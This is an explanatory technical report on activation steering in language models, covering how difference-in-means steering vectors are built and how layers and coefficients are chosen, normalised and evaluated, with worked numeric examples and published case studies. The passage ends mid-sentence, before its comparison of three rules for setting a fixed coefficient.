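# Choosing layers and coefficients for activation steering: common rules, how they fail, and how to check a choice

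## What activation steering changes and what has to be chosen

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Researchers have used the method to make models more or less likely to refuse requests, flatter the user, make up facts or prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

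Steering a model requires choosing where in the model to add the vector and how strongly to add it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how the intended behaviour never appears if the vector is added too weakly, and how the model's performance collapses if it is added too strongly. The choice of location matters as much as the choice of strength, and the two are hard to make separately.

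### Layers, the residual stream and the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, has 4,096 numbers in each vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Braun (2025) describes these steps in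 more detail in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

Each layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless one of them removes it, and the paper reports hints that some components do remove information.

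This additive structure makes steering possible. A vector added at a middle layer becomes part of the sum, just as each layer's output does. Later layers then compute from the altered sum, and attention can carry the change to later tokens.

### Building the vector

Early methods used a separate run of gradient descent to find each steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) presented Activation Addition, which needs no optimisation. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the residual stream at one layer in both runs, and takes the difference. Adding this difference while GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" produced a declaration of affection. The choice of contrasting prompt mattered, because the paper lists "Love" paired with an empty prompt among the method's failures.

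A single pair is a weak basis for a direction, since two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs built from multiple-choice questions. One question of this type, which Braun reproduces, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The positive copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and the negative copy ends with the other letter. Everything before the letter is the same in both copies, so subtraction removes most of it. The remainder contains the model's representation of having chosen impatiently, some noise specific to that question, and a trace of the letter. Averaging reduces the noise. It also cancels the trace of the letter if the impatient answer is (A) in about half of the questions and (B) in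 the rest.

Write a⁺ᵢ for the activation on the positive copy of question i at the chosen layer, and a⁻ᵢ for the activation on the negative copy. With N questions the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the positive and the negative activations. The two expressions are equal because a sum of differences is a difference of sums, and the second gives the construction its name, difference in means. It also shows that strict pairing is optional. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate the method with one set of safe prompts and one set of malicious ones, each averaged by itself.

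Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, supply a reason for preferring this vector to others. Suppose that one fixed vector v has to carry every negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, with closeness measured by squared distance. Let d stand for the difference a⁺ − a⁻ within a pair, and E for the average over pairs. Then

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − E[d]‖² + ‖E[d] − v‖²

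The first term on the right does not contain v, and the second is zero when v = E[d], which is the difference in means. Im and Li also compared the difference in means with two vectors from principal component analysis and one from a trained classifier. It gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

The theorem covers only distances between activations at one layer, not what later layers do with the steered activations. If only these distances mattered, the right strength would always be one copy of v, which moves the negative average exactly onto the positive average. Im and Li did not assume this in their own experiments. They tried six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 and used a separate set of questions to choose among them.

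### The update, with numbers

Steering replaces the residual stream vector h at the chosen layer by a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α is a signed number. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose residual stream holds two numbers per token, and three contrast pairs for impatience:

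| Pair | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 0). All three pairs have the same first coordinate, while the second varies and averages to zero.

Suppose a new question produces h = (1, 3), and the model has only two possible next tokens, "now" and "later". The score for "now" is the first coordinate of h, and the score for "later" is the second. Without steering, the probability of "now" is e¹/(e¹ + e³), or about 0.12.

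| α | h + αv | Probability of "now" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) | 0.02 |
| 0 | (1, 3) | 0.12 |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 0.88 |
| 5 | (11, 3) | 0.9997 |

At α = 1, a steering vector built from pair 1 alone would have given 0.73, and one built from pair 2 alone would have given 0.27. Building a vector from one pair is unreliable because the result depends on which pair happens to be used.

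The toy example leaves out the main difficulty because its scores are read directly from the steered vector, so increasing α only makes "now" more likely. In a real model, many non-linear layers lie between the addition and the output, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given position. Nobody can calculate the effect of α = 5 by hand, so people run the steered model and examine its output.

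### What a setting contains

A setting for a given steering vector consists of the chosen layer or layers, coefficient (including its sign), and token positions.

Most of the work discussed here adds the vector at a single layer, though some methods intervene at every layer. A layer number copied from one codebase to another can be off by one, because Turner and colleagues add the vector to the input of layer l, while Braun adds it to the output of the l-th block.

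Reversing the sign of the coefficient α often reverses the effect, but not always. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 13, the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1 and fell to 0.45 at α = −1. The average probability of the sycophantic answer, however, fell from 0.63 in both cases, to 0.60 at α = 1 and 0.56 at α = −1. A vector built to increase a behaviour may therefore fail to do so at a particular setting, and only measuring the effect will show this.

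Steering methods differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the prompt, so it acts on each new token the model writes. In its multiple-choice experiments, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. A coefficient tuned for adding the vector at one token may not suit adding it at every token of a long reply.

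The rest of this report covers the choice of layer and coefficient, and keeps the token positions that the experimenters used. The layer and coefficient cannot be chosen independently, partly because the steering vector changes with the layer. The difference in means at layer 10 has a different direction and length from the one at layer 20, so α = 1 adds a different vector at each layer.

The length of the residual stream also varies by layer. Turner and colleagues found it much shorter in the early layers of GPT-2-XL than around layer 20. Suppose the stream in the toy model were ten times as long at a later layer, (10, 30) instead of (1, 3). Adding (2, 0) turns the short vector by about 27 degrees and the long one by about 3. The turn matters more than the raw distance because transformer layers normalise the length of their input before computing with it. The later layer would need α =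 10 for the same turn. The usual correction is to use relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream. A vector added early also passes through more layers that can build on it or erase it, and rescaling cannot remove this effect.

A layer that scores badly with a coefficient of α = 1 might be the best one at α = 3. Fixing either the layer or the coefficient first can therefore lead to the wrong choice of the other. The straightforward remedy is a sweep, which runs the steered model at many combinations of layer and coefficient and scores each one.

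### Scoring, data and the size of a sweep

Researchers score behaviour in two main ways. In a forced choice, the model picks between two given answers, and the score is its accuracy or the probability it gives the answer that matches the behaviour. In judged free text, the model writes a reply and a judge, often another language model, rates how much of the behaviour the reply shows. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10. Forced choice takes far less compute, but it has its own flaws, which can lead to a poor choice of layer or coefficient in a sweep.

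Whatever the selection metric, activation steering uses data to build the vector, choose the layer and coefficient, and test that choice. Hundia and colleagues use separate data for each step in their multiple-choice experiments. For each behaviour, they build the vector from 300 training examples. They then score the steered model on 50 validation examples at every layer and coefficient, and choose the setting with the best score. They use the 50 test examples only to report how well the chosen setting does.

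The second and third jobs are easy to merge by accident because both involve running the steered model on questions that weren't used to build the vector. But if an experimenter tries a hundred settings on 50 questions and keeps the best one, its score partly reflects a good fit to those particular questions, each of which moves accuracy by two percentage points. This can happen even with questions described as "held-out", because they may have been held out only from building the vector. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, chose the layer by a sweep on the same 50 held-out questions on which they then reported the effects of steering.

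Almost all the work in a sweep goes into scoring the settings. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector, and a single pass through the model can record activations at every layer. But each combination of layer and coefficient needs its own steered run, because it changes the computation. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers (10 to 31) with five coefficients (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), which makes 110 steered runs per behaviour, or 5,500 answers on a validation set of 50. Across their five behaviours and three models, that comes to 1,650 runs. For free text they set aside 32 validation prompts per behaviour, so a sweep of 110 settings would give a judge 3,520 replies to read.

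Even this grid is small, since it uses only one scheme of token positions and omits negative coefficients, which would double its size. Adding the vector at any two of the 22 layers, with one shared coefficient, would give 231 pairs of layers and 1,155 runs.

Researchers disagree about how often a new sweep of layers and coefficients is needed. Turner and colleagues, who searched coefficients from about 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, wrote that good values are stable in practice and that a new use does not need a new sweep. They gave no full statistics for this, and the values in their own examples do not look especially stable. Five of their working vectors for GPT-2-XL are at layers 6, 15, 20, 23 and 24, with coefficients of 15, 4, 10, 1 and 10. Hundia and colleagues argue that the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so each new combination needs its own sweep.

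## Measuring steering strength across layers and models

The lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream vary between layers and models, and the vector's length also varies between behaviours. The same α can therefore make a large change to the residual stream in one case and a negligible one in another.

Averaging explains much of the variation in steering vector length between behaviours. Braun found that the activation differences of individual contrast pairs have similar lengths in every dataset, but the steering vectors computed from them vary widely in length. This happens because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The average of (2, 0) and (2, 0) has length 2, but the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which has length 1.4. At α = 1, steering therefore moves activations further for a behaviour with consistent pairs than for one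 with inconsistent pairs.

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, and in *Angular Steering* (2025) its length grew exponentially in every model tested. At a hypothetical 5 percent per layer, the stream would be more than four times as long after 30 layers. Growth can be less regular. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that the stream's length in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rises quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises steeply near the output.

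### Relative strength

Relative strength compares the push with the stream:

η = |α|·‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and r is the mean length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. Running the model without steering on ordinary prompts and averaging the lengths over token positions gives an estimate of r. One average per layer is a reasonable summary, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found little variation in length within a layer. In some models, however, the vector at the first token position is far longer than the rest, and the average should exclude it.

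If v is perpendicular to the stream, the push turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is η. This angle is about 11 degrees at η = 0.2 and 45 degrees at η = 1. A push in the stream's own direction changes only the stream's length.

The following numbers are illustrative:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, ‖v‖ | 3 | 5 |
| Mean length of the stream, r | 20 | 100 |
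| η at α = 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| α needed for η = 0.20 | 1.33 | 4 |

The steering vector is longer at layer 25, but the same α gives only a third of the relative strength there because the stream is five times as long. To equalise the two layers, choose a value of η and solve for the coefficient:

α = η·r / ‖v‖

For η = 0.20, this gives 0.20 × 20 / 3 = 1.33 at layer 10 and 0.20 × 100 / 5 = 4 at layer 25. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses the same conversion to compare depths. η has no sign, so the direction of steering has to be stated separately.

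### Normalisation conventions

Published coefficients are hard to compare because researchers scale the steering vector differently before multiplying it by α. In the table below, v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and α is positive.

| Convention | Steered vector | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | h + αv | α‖v‖ / r |
| Unit vector | h + αv̂ | α / r |
| Unit vector scaled to the stream | h + αr v̂ | α |
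| Vectors rescaled to a shared length m within a layer | h + αm v̂ | αm / r |
| Rotation by an angle | h turned within a plane | depends on h |

*Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately uses raw vectors, so the data determine the length that α multiplies. Inconsistent pairs then produce a vector that steers weakly, which may be a sensible default. But a reader who sees two behaviours steered at α = 1 cannot tell that one was steered much more strongly. When the paper compares methods of building vectors, it rescales all the vectors to the same length, so that a method doesn't seem to find a better direction just because its vector is longer.

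With a unit vector, α is the distance the activation moves. This removes differences in vector length between behaviours but doesn't account for the norm of the residual stream, r. A push of 50 is large if r is 100 and small if r is 5,000.

Scaling the unit vector by r makes the coefficient equal to η. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's activation instead of the layer's mean and sweeps the coefficient from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This convention discards the original length of v, so a short v no longer serves as a warning that most of the pairs cancelled. At the same coefficient, such a vector gets as large a push as one on which all the pairs agree.

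*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses a similar convention that gives a different strength. It rescales each steering vector to the length of the mean activation, which can be shorter than the mean length of the activations. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their mean is (3, 0), which has length 3. For these activations, a coefficient of 1 would mean η = 0.6.

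Raj rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their mean length at each layer. This makes α comparable between behaviours at one layer, but not between layers or models. The steering strength at α = 1 also depends on which behaviours are studied, because adding an eighth with a very long vector would raise the mean and strengthen steering for the other seven.

### Rotation

Adding a vector usually changes the residual stream's length as well as its direction. Later layers normalise their input, but length still matters because their outputs make up a smaller share of a longer stream. Rotating the stream changes only its direction.

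The method rotates the part of h that lies in a chosen plane by an angle θ and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The plane is defined by the steering direction and a second direction at a right angle to it. For example, h = (3, 4, 12) has length 13. If the plane is that of the first two coordinates, a quarter turn gives (−4, 3, 12), which also has length 13. Adding (5, 0, 0) to h instead would give (8, 4, 12), which has length about 15.

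Dang and Ngo prove that their rotation always preserves length. They also claim that the implementation in *Angular Steering* does not, but the formula they give for it does. That formula replaces the part of h inside the plane with a vector of equal length at a chosen target angle. With a target of 0 degrees, (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), which also has length 13. The difference between the methods is that θ is the size of the rotation in Dang and Ngo's version but the final angle in *Angular Steering*, which therefore barely moves an activation already near the target.

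*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, spherical interpolation, which turns the whole activation vector toward the steering direction until the cosine of the angle between them reaches a chosen value. Here too, the size of the push depends on the token's original activation.

The angle alone therefore doesn't determine how far h moves. If the part of h inside the plane has length p, a turn of θ moves h by 2p·sin(θ/2). In the example p is 5, so a quarter turn moves h by 7.1, or 0.54 of its length. If p were 1, the same turn would move h by only 0.11 of its length. Preserving length also does not guarantee a useful effect. In an experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT by Nguyen and colleagues, Angular Steering maintained performance on other tasks but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Vector addition succeeded 30 to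 40 percent of the time, but performance on other tasks dropped by 10 to 20 percent.

### Moving a coefficient between models

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used unit vectors to reduce sycophancy in two models. Their main coefficients were ±2000 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B and ±200 at layer 32 of Qwen 3 32B. They attribute the tenfold difference to the smaller residual-stream norm at Qwen's layer. Copying a coefficient between models can make the output useless. In one control run, they added a random vector to Qwen with a coefficient of 2000, a default from the Gemma configuration, and the model gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual prompts.

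The factor of ten was only a rough correction, because Kelkar and colleagues chose each model's range by watching where its output degraded, without calculating relative strength. They also added ten random vectors to each model at the coefficients used for the main results. At the positive coefficient, these vectors changed the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by an average of −0.15 in Gemma and −0.76 in Qwen. Either the relative push was still larger in Qwen, or Qwen is more sensitive to a push of the same relative size. Measuring r in both models would help separate the two explanations.

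Raw coefficients can also distort comparisons within a model family. Wu, Zhao and Chen steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). Larger models appeared easier to steer when they used raw vectors with a fixed layer and coefficient. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. The trend was no longer significant once they scaled the steering vector to the stream's length and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength.

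The units and the scoring method both contributed. The original analysis scored only the probability of the target's first token. When Wu and colleagues instead scored the target concept against a control concept, even raw coefficients at a fixed layer showed no significant trend.

### Sweeps at one fixed coefficient

A sweep that uses the same α at every layer compares the layers at unequal relative strengths. In the illustrative table above, α = 1 gives η = 0.15 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 25. If each 0.01 of η raised the behaviour score by one point at layer 10 and two points at layer 25, the sweep would record gains of 15 and 10 points and select layer 10. At η = 0.15 in both layers, the gains would be 15 and 30 points. The sweep would therefore select layer 10 only because it was steered more strongly, even though layer 25 responds more at the same relative strength.

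A large coefficient can cause the opposite error. The layer with the largest relative push may produce incoherent text, so another layer scores better because its push is still in the narrow useful range. Results in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper steers Gemma 2 2B with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. At fixed coefficients, steering later layers generally gave higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and large coefficients reduced accuracy when applied to early layers. The residual stream has a smaller norm in early layers, so the same coefficient is a larger relative push there. This comparison therefore cannot show that later layers are inherently better for steering.

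Raj's layer search avoids part of the problem. It first tests every layer at α = ±1, then tests the nine layers around the best one at coefficients from −2 to 2. This makes it possible to compare those nine layers, each at its own best coefficient in that range. The search tests the remaining layers only at ±1, so it could miss one that needs α = 2.

A simple remedy is to sweep the same values of η at every layer, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and convert each to that layer's α. This takes the same number of steered runs as a sweep over four raw coefficients, plus some unsteered runs to measure r.

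### Whether equal relative strength means equal effect

Equal η does not produce equal effects. Raj fixed η at 0.20 and steered four models at seven depths, using the vector for one behaviour while measuring each of the other six. The average absolute change in the measured probabilities was about 0.036 at a fractional depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Raj measured spillover onto other behaviours, so these results do not show where the intended effect would be largest.

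Wu and colleagues measured the intended effect at η = 1 in four models and found that it increased with depth and peaked in the late layers. The two experiments measured different things and found different peaks, so a universal correction for depth is unlikely. Wu and colleagues also warn that scaling by the stream's length "does not guarantee equal functional dose across models".

Later layers can weaken a steering change made at an earlier layer. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The researchers altered the models' internal signal of how far this process had gone, starting at layer 6. By the final blocks, the signal had mostly returned to its unsteered value, though extreme changes left a lasting difference.

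Later layers can also amplify a push, by an amount that depends on its direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared two changes of equal size, and so equal relative strength, at the same layers. One changed the residual stream's direction and the other changed its length. By the final layer, the change in direction had grown by a factor of 24.8 and the change in length by a factor of 7.8.

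Layers that amplify a small push more are not necessarily better places to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) pushed the residual stream at each layer of Gemma-2-2B in ten random directions, by 1 percent of the stream's norm, and measured the change in the output scores per unit of push. Layers with a larger response tended to be worse places to add a steering vector, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 across five groups of tasks. These correlations need some caution because the size of the push, which the measure divides by, depends on the stream's norm. Even if a 1 percent push changed the output equally at every layer, the measured response would be smaller at layers where the norm is larger.

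Pushes of the same length can also do different amounts of damage. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the side effects of a push by giving more weight to directions in which the model's activations are usually large. If one direction has a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, a push of length 1 has nine times as much estimated damage in the first direction as in the second. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, higher estimated damage went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks they tested, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Two behaviours steered at the same layer with the same η may therefore need different limits on their strength.

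## How output changes as the coefficient rises, and rules for setting it

Relative strength makes coefficients comparable, but how large a coefficient should be depends on how the model's output changes as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out this change mathematically for a very simple model, then tested the results on eleven real ones.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simple model holds one vector h for each context in its training data and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. It has no attention, normalisation or stack of layers. Steering changes the scores to W(h + αv), where v is a difference in means.

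The paper makes several assumptions to simplify the mathematics. It treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, so joy would be a fixed list of words that belong to no other concept. It assumes that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. It also assumes perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a list of words.

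With perfect training, a token's score equals the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant shared by all tokens. Multiplying v by W therefore gives each token z its average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones, again up to a shared constant. The paper calls this difference the token's log-odds, M(z). Steering adds αM(z) to the token's score, which gives

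p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token's weight grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate set by M.

The next table applies this formula to an invented vocabulary of four words, steered toward joy.

| α | "joyful" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | "sad" (M = −1) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
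| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | <0.01 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.999 |

### Peaks, an S-shaped curve and a quadratic cost

The probability of "happy" rises to about 0.26 near α = 1.8 and then falls, even though "happy" is a joy word. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. Increasing α raises that average because it moves probability toward tokens with high M. The average eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M.

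Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As α rises, the tokens with the highest M become steadily more probable, those with the lowest M become steadily less probable, and every other token's probability has a single peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. In the table, "the" climbs slightly to 0.62 near α = 0.4, long before "happy" peaks.

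The target concept as a whole behaves more simply. Its total probability always increases with α and follows an S-shaped curve, as the last column shows: slow at first, fastest in the middle, then nearly flat. A concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M disappears at both extremes. (The paper's prose describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but its formula gives a limit of zero.)

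Steering also has a cost for ordinary text. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. For small α, the increase caused by steering is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and a curve is flat at its minimum. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the cost. In the four-word example the variance is 0.43, so the formula gives 0.05 at α = 0.5 and 0.21 at α = 1. The exact values are 0.06 and 0.25. By α = 2 the approximation has become poor, with 0.86 against an exact 1.20.

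The paper concludes from this result that steering always harms overall performance. That follows for a perfectly trained model. A real model's cross-entropy is not exactly at its minimum in every direction, so a very small push could in principle lower it or leave it unchanged. Also, not all of a rise in cross-entropy is damage, since steering is supposed to change the model's predictions.

### What happens at very large coefficients

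For real transformers, rather than the simple model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the token scores come to depend only on the direction of v as α grows without limit. Each later layer normalises its input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The stream therefore becomes almost entirely αv, and the final normalisation before the token scores removes its magnitude.

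In the two-dimensional example from the first section, with v = (2, 0) and α = 1,000, a prompt with h = (1, 3) gives (2001, 3) and one with h = (3, 1) gives (2003, 1). Rescaled to length 1, both are (1.00, 0.00) to two decimal places, so the model produces the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. Cross-entropy also stops rising, because the output no longer changes.

### Tests on eleven models

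The eleven models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They built most of the vectors from 500 passages that expressed the concept and 500 that did not. Vectors built from ten of each showed the same patterns.

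Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large α in all the models, as the theory predicts. Von Rütte and colleagues had earlier reported a quadratic trend without making clear how far it extends. The new results show that it holds only near zero.

The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted, though the plots show only a selected sample, the eight tokens that were most likely at a very high coefficient (usually α = 200). The theory was less successful at identifying which tokens become most likely at large α. These were the tokens with the most extreme log-odds when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not when it was added at a middle layer, where most people steer.

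The prediction of an S-shaped curve had the weakest support. For each coefficient, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model marked whether the concept was present in each reply. The paper calls the resulting curves "mostly sigmoidal" and reports that the prediction was "more often true than false" in its additional plots. Difficult concepts such as lying gave messier curves than easy ones such as joy, and steering at early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

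In some cases the most likely token at a given strength was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation. This does not fit the simple model, in which the target concept's tokens have log-odds above zero and all others have log-odds of zero or below. In that model, increasing the strength always makes punctuation less likely relative to the concept's words.

The judge caused another mismatch when Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil. The concept score rose early, dipped and then rose again. It rose early because the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of this false rise.

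The original judging prompt also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A model that repeated "murderous" endlessly would get a perfect score for evil, so an S-shaped curve that stays high at large α is not evidence that the steered model is still usable there.

### Why the useful range is in the middle

These results explain why both very small and very large coefficients fail. Near zero, the target concept's probability grows in proportion to α while the damage to the output grows with α², so a small push does little harm but may have no visible effect. For example, a word whose probability triples from 0.001 to 0.003 will still hardly ever appear in a reply.

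At high coefficients, the S-curve flattens while cross-entropy keeps rising. In the four-word example, going from α = 1 to α = 2 raises the probability of a joy word by 0.38 and cross-entropy by 0.95. Going from α = 3 to α = 5 raises the probability by only 0.06 but cross-entropy by 4.1. This second increase mostly moves probability from "happy" to "joyful", so the model repeats "joyful" where it previously produced either word.

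A larger coefficient can therefore lower a behaviour's score on any measure that needs a sensible reply. A model steered toward honesty can give an honest answer only if it responds to the question, and at extreme strengths the question no longer affects the output. Even a score based on one token can fall while the concept as a whole becomes more likely, as happens with the token "happy" above α = 1.8.

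The theory does not give the middle range for a particular model and vector. The location of each token's peak depends on the context, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues take as a reason to adapt the strength to the prompt. A fixed coefficient can work across prompts only if their useful ranges overlap enough.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) documents a detailed public search for a single coefficient. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. Louapre tried to reproduce the effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the Eiffel Tower, using a unit vector at layer 15 taken from a sparse autoencoder rather than from a difference in means.

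Louapre measured the norm of the residual stream at each layer to choose the range of coefficients to search. The norm was roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 at layer 15. A steering vector with a larger norm than the residual stream seemed likely to overwhelm it, so the sweep ran from α = 0 to about 15, a relative strength of 0 to 1. The model answered 50 prompts at each coefficient, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction, and fluency.

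Doubling the coefficient α was enough to go from no visible effect to gibberish. Below α = 5, the model behaved almost as if unsteered. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Above 10, it mentioned the tower less, and its output turned into strings such as "E E E E E".

To choose the best coefficient, Louapre combined the three scores using their harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero. The ordinary average would have selected no steering, because an unsteered model scores about 0 for the concept, 2 for instruction following and 2 for fluency, which averages 1.33. The harmonic mean was highest at α = 8.5, a relative strength of 0.57, which Louapre summarized as "about half" of the typical activation length. The average scores there were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for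 fluency.

Those averages include many failed answers. In a larger evaluation on 400 prompts, the harmonic mean averaged 0.44 at α = 8.5. An answer with no zero scores has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at most 44 percent of the answers avoided a zero. An unsteered model told in its system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower averaged 1.67.

The range was narrow partly because it varied by prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 but produced gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11.

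The exact value of 8.5 is also uncertain. Louapre describes the harmonic-mean curve as very noisy even with 50 prompts per point. By the significance formula in the article, the mean scores for two coefficients must differ by about 0.39 standard deviations to be significant with 50 answers each, or 0.14 with 400 each. A sweep of this size can find the region between 7 and 9 but can't reliably separate 8 from 8.5.

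Half the activation length is a reasonable place to start a search, but that figure comes from one concept at one layer of one model. Raj found measurable effects at a relative strength of 0.20, and Wu and colleagues worked at 1. In Louapre's experiment, those strengths correspond to α = 3, which had no visible effect, and α = 15, at which the text had collapsed. The results differ partly because Raj and Wu's group both measured probabilities, which can change when the written text doesn't and can still be computed after the text has become useless.

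Copying a rule from another model failed here too. Anthropic had reported using coefficients of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. For Louapre's feature, that would be about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

Sampling settings also affect the result. Louapre lowered the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and added a penalty for repeating earlier tokens. Together these changes improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower. A coefficient chosen under one set of sampling settings may therefore look too strong or too weak under another.

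### Three rules on one set of scores

People who want one fixed coefficient usually follow one of three rules: take the largest value before the output visibly breaks down, the value with the highest behaviour score among those that keep coherence above a set minimum, or the value that brings coherence to a chosen target. The following scores are invented, on scales from 0 to 100.

| α | Behaviour | Coherence |
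|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 |
| 1 | 18 | 94 |
| 2 | 35 | 92 |
| 3 | 58 | 88 |
| 4 | 72 | 81 |
| 5 | 78 | 70 |
| 6 | 66 | 52 |
| 7 | 40 | 25 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 |

Suppose that text below a coherence of 50 looks plainly broken, that the floor is 90 percent of unsteered coherence (0.9 × 95 = 85.5), and that the target is 80. The three rules then select different coefficients:

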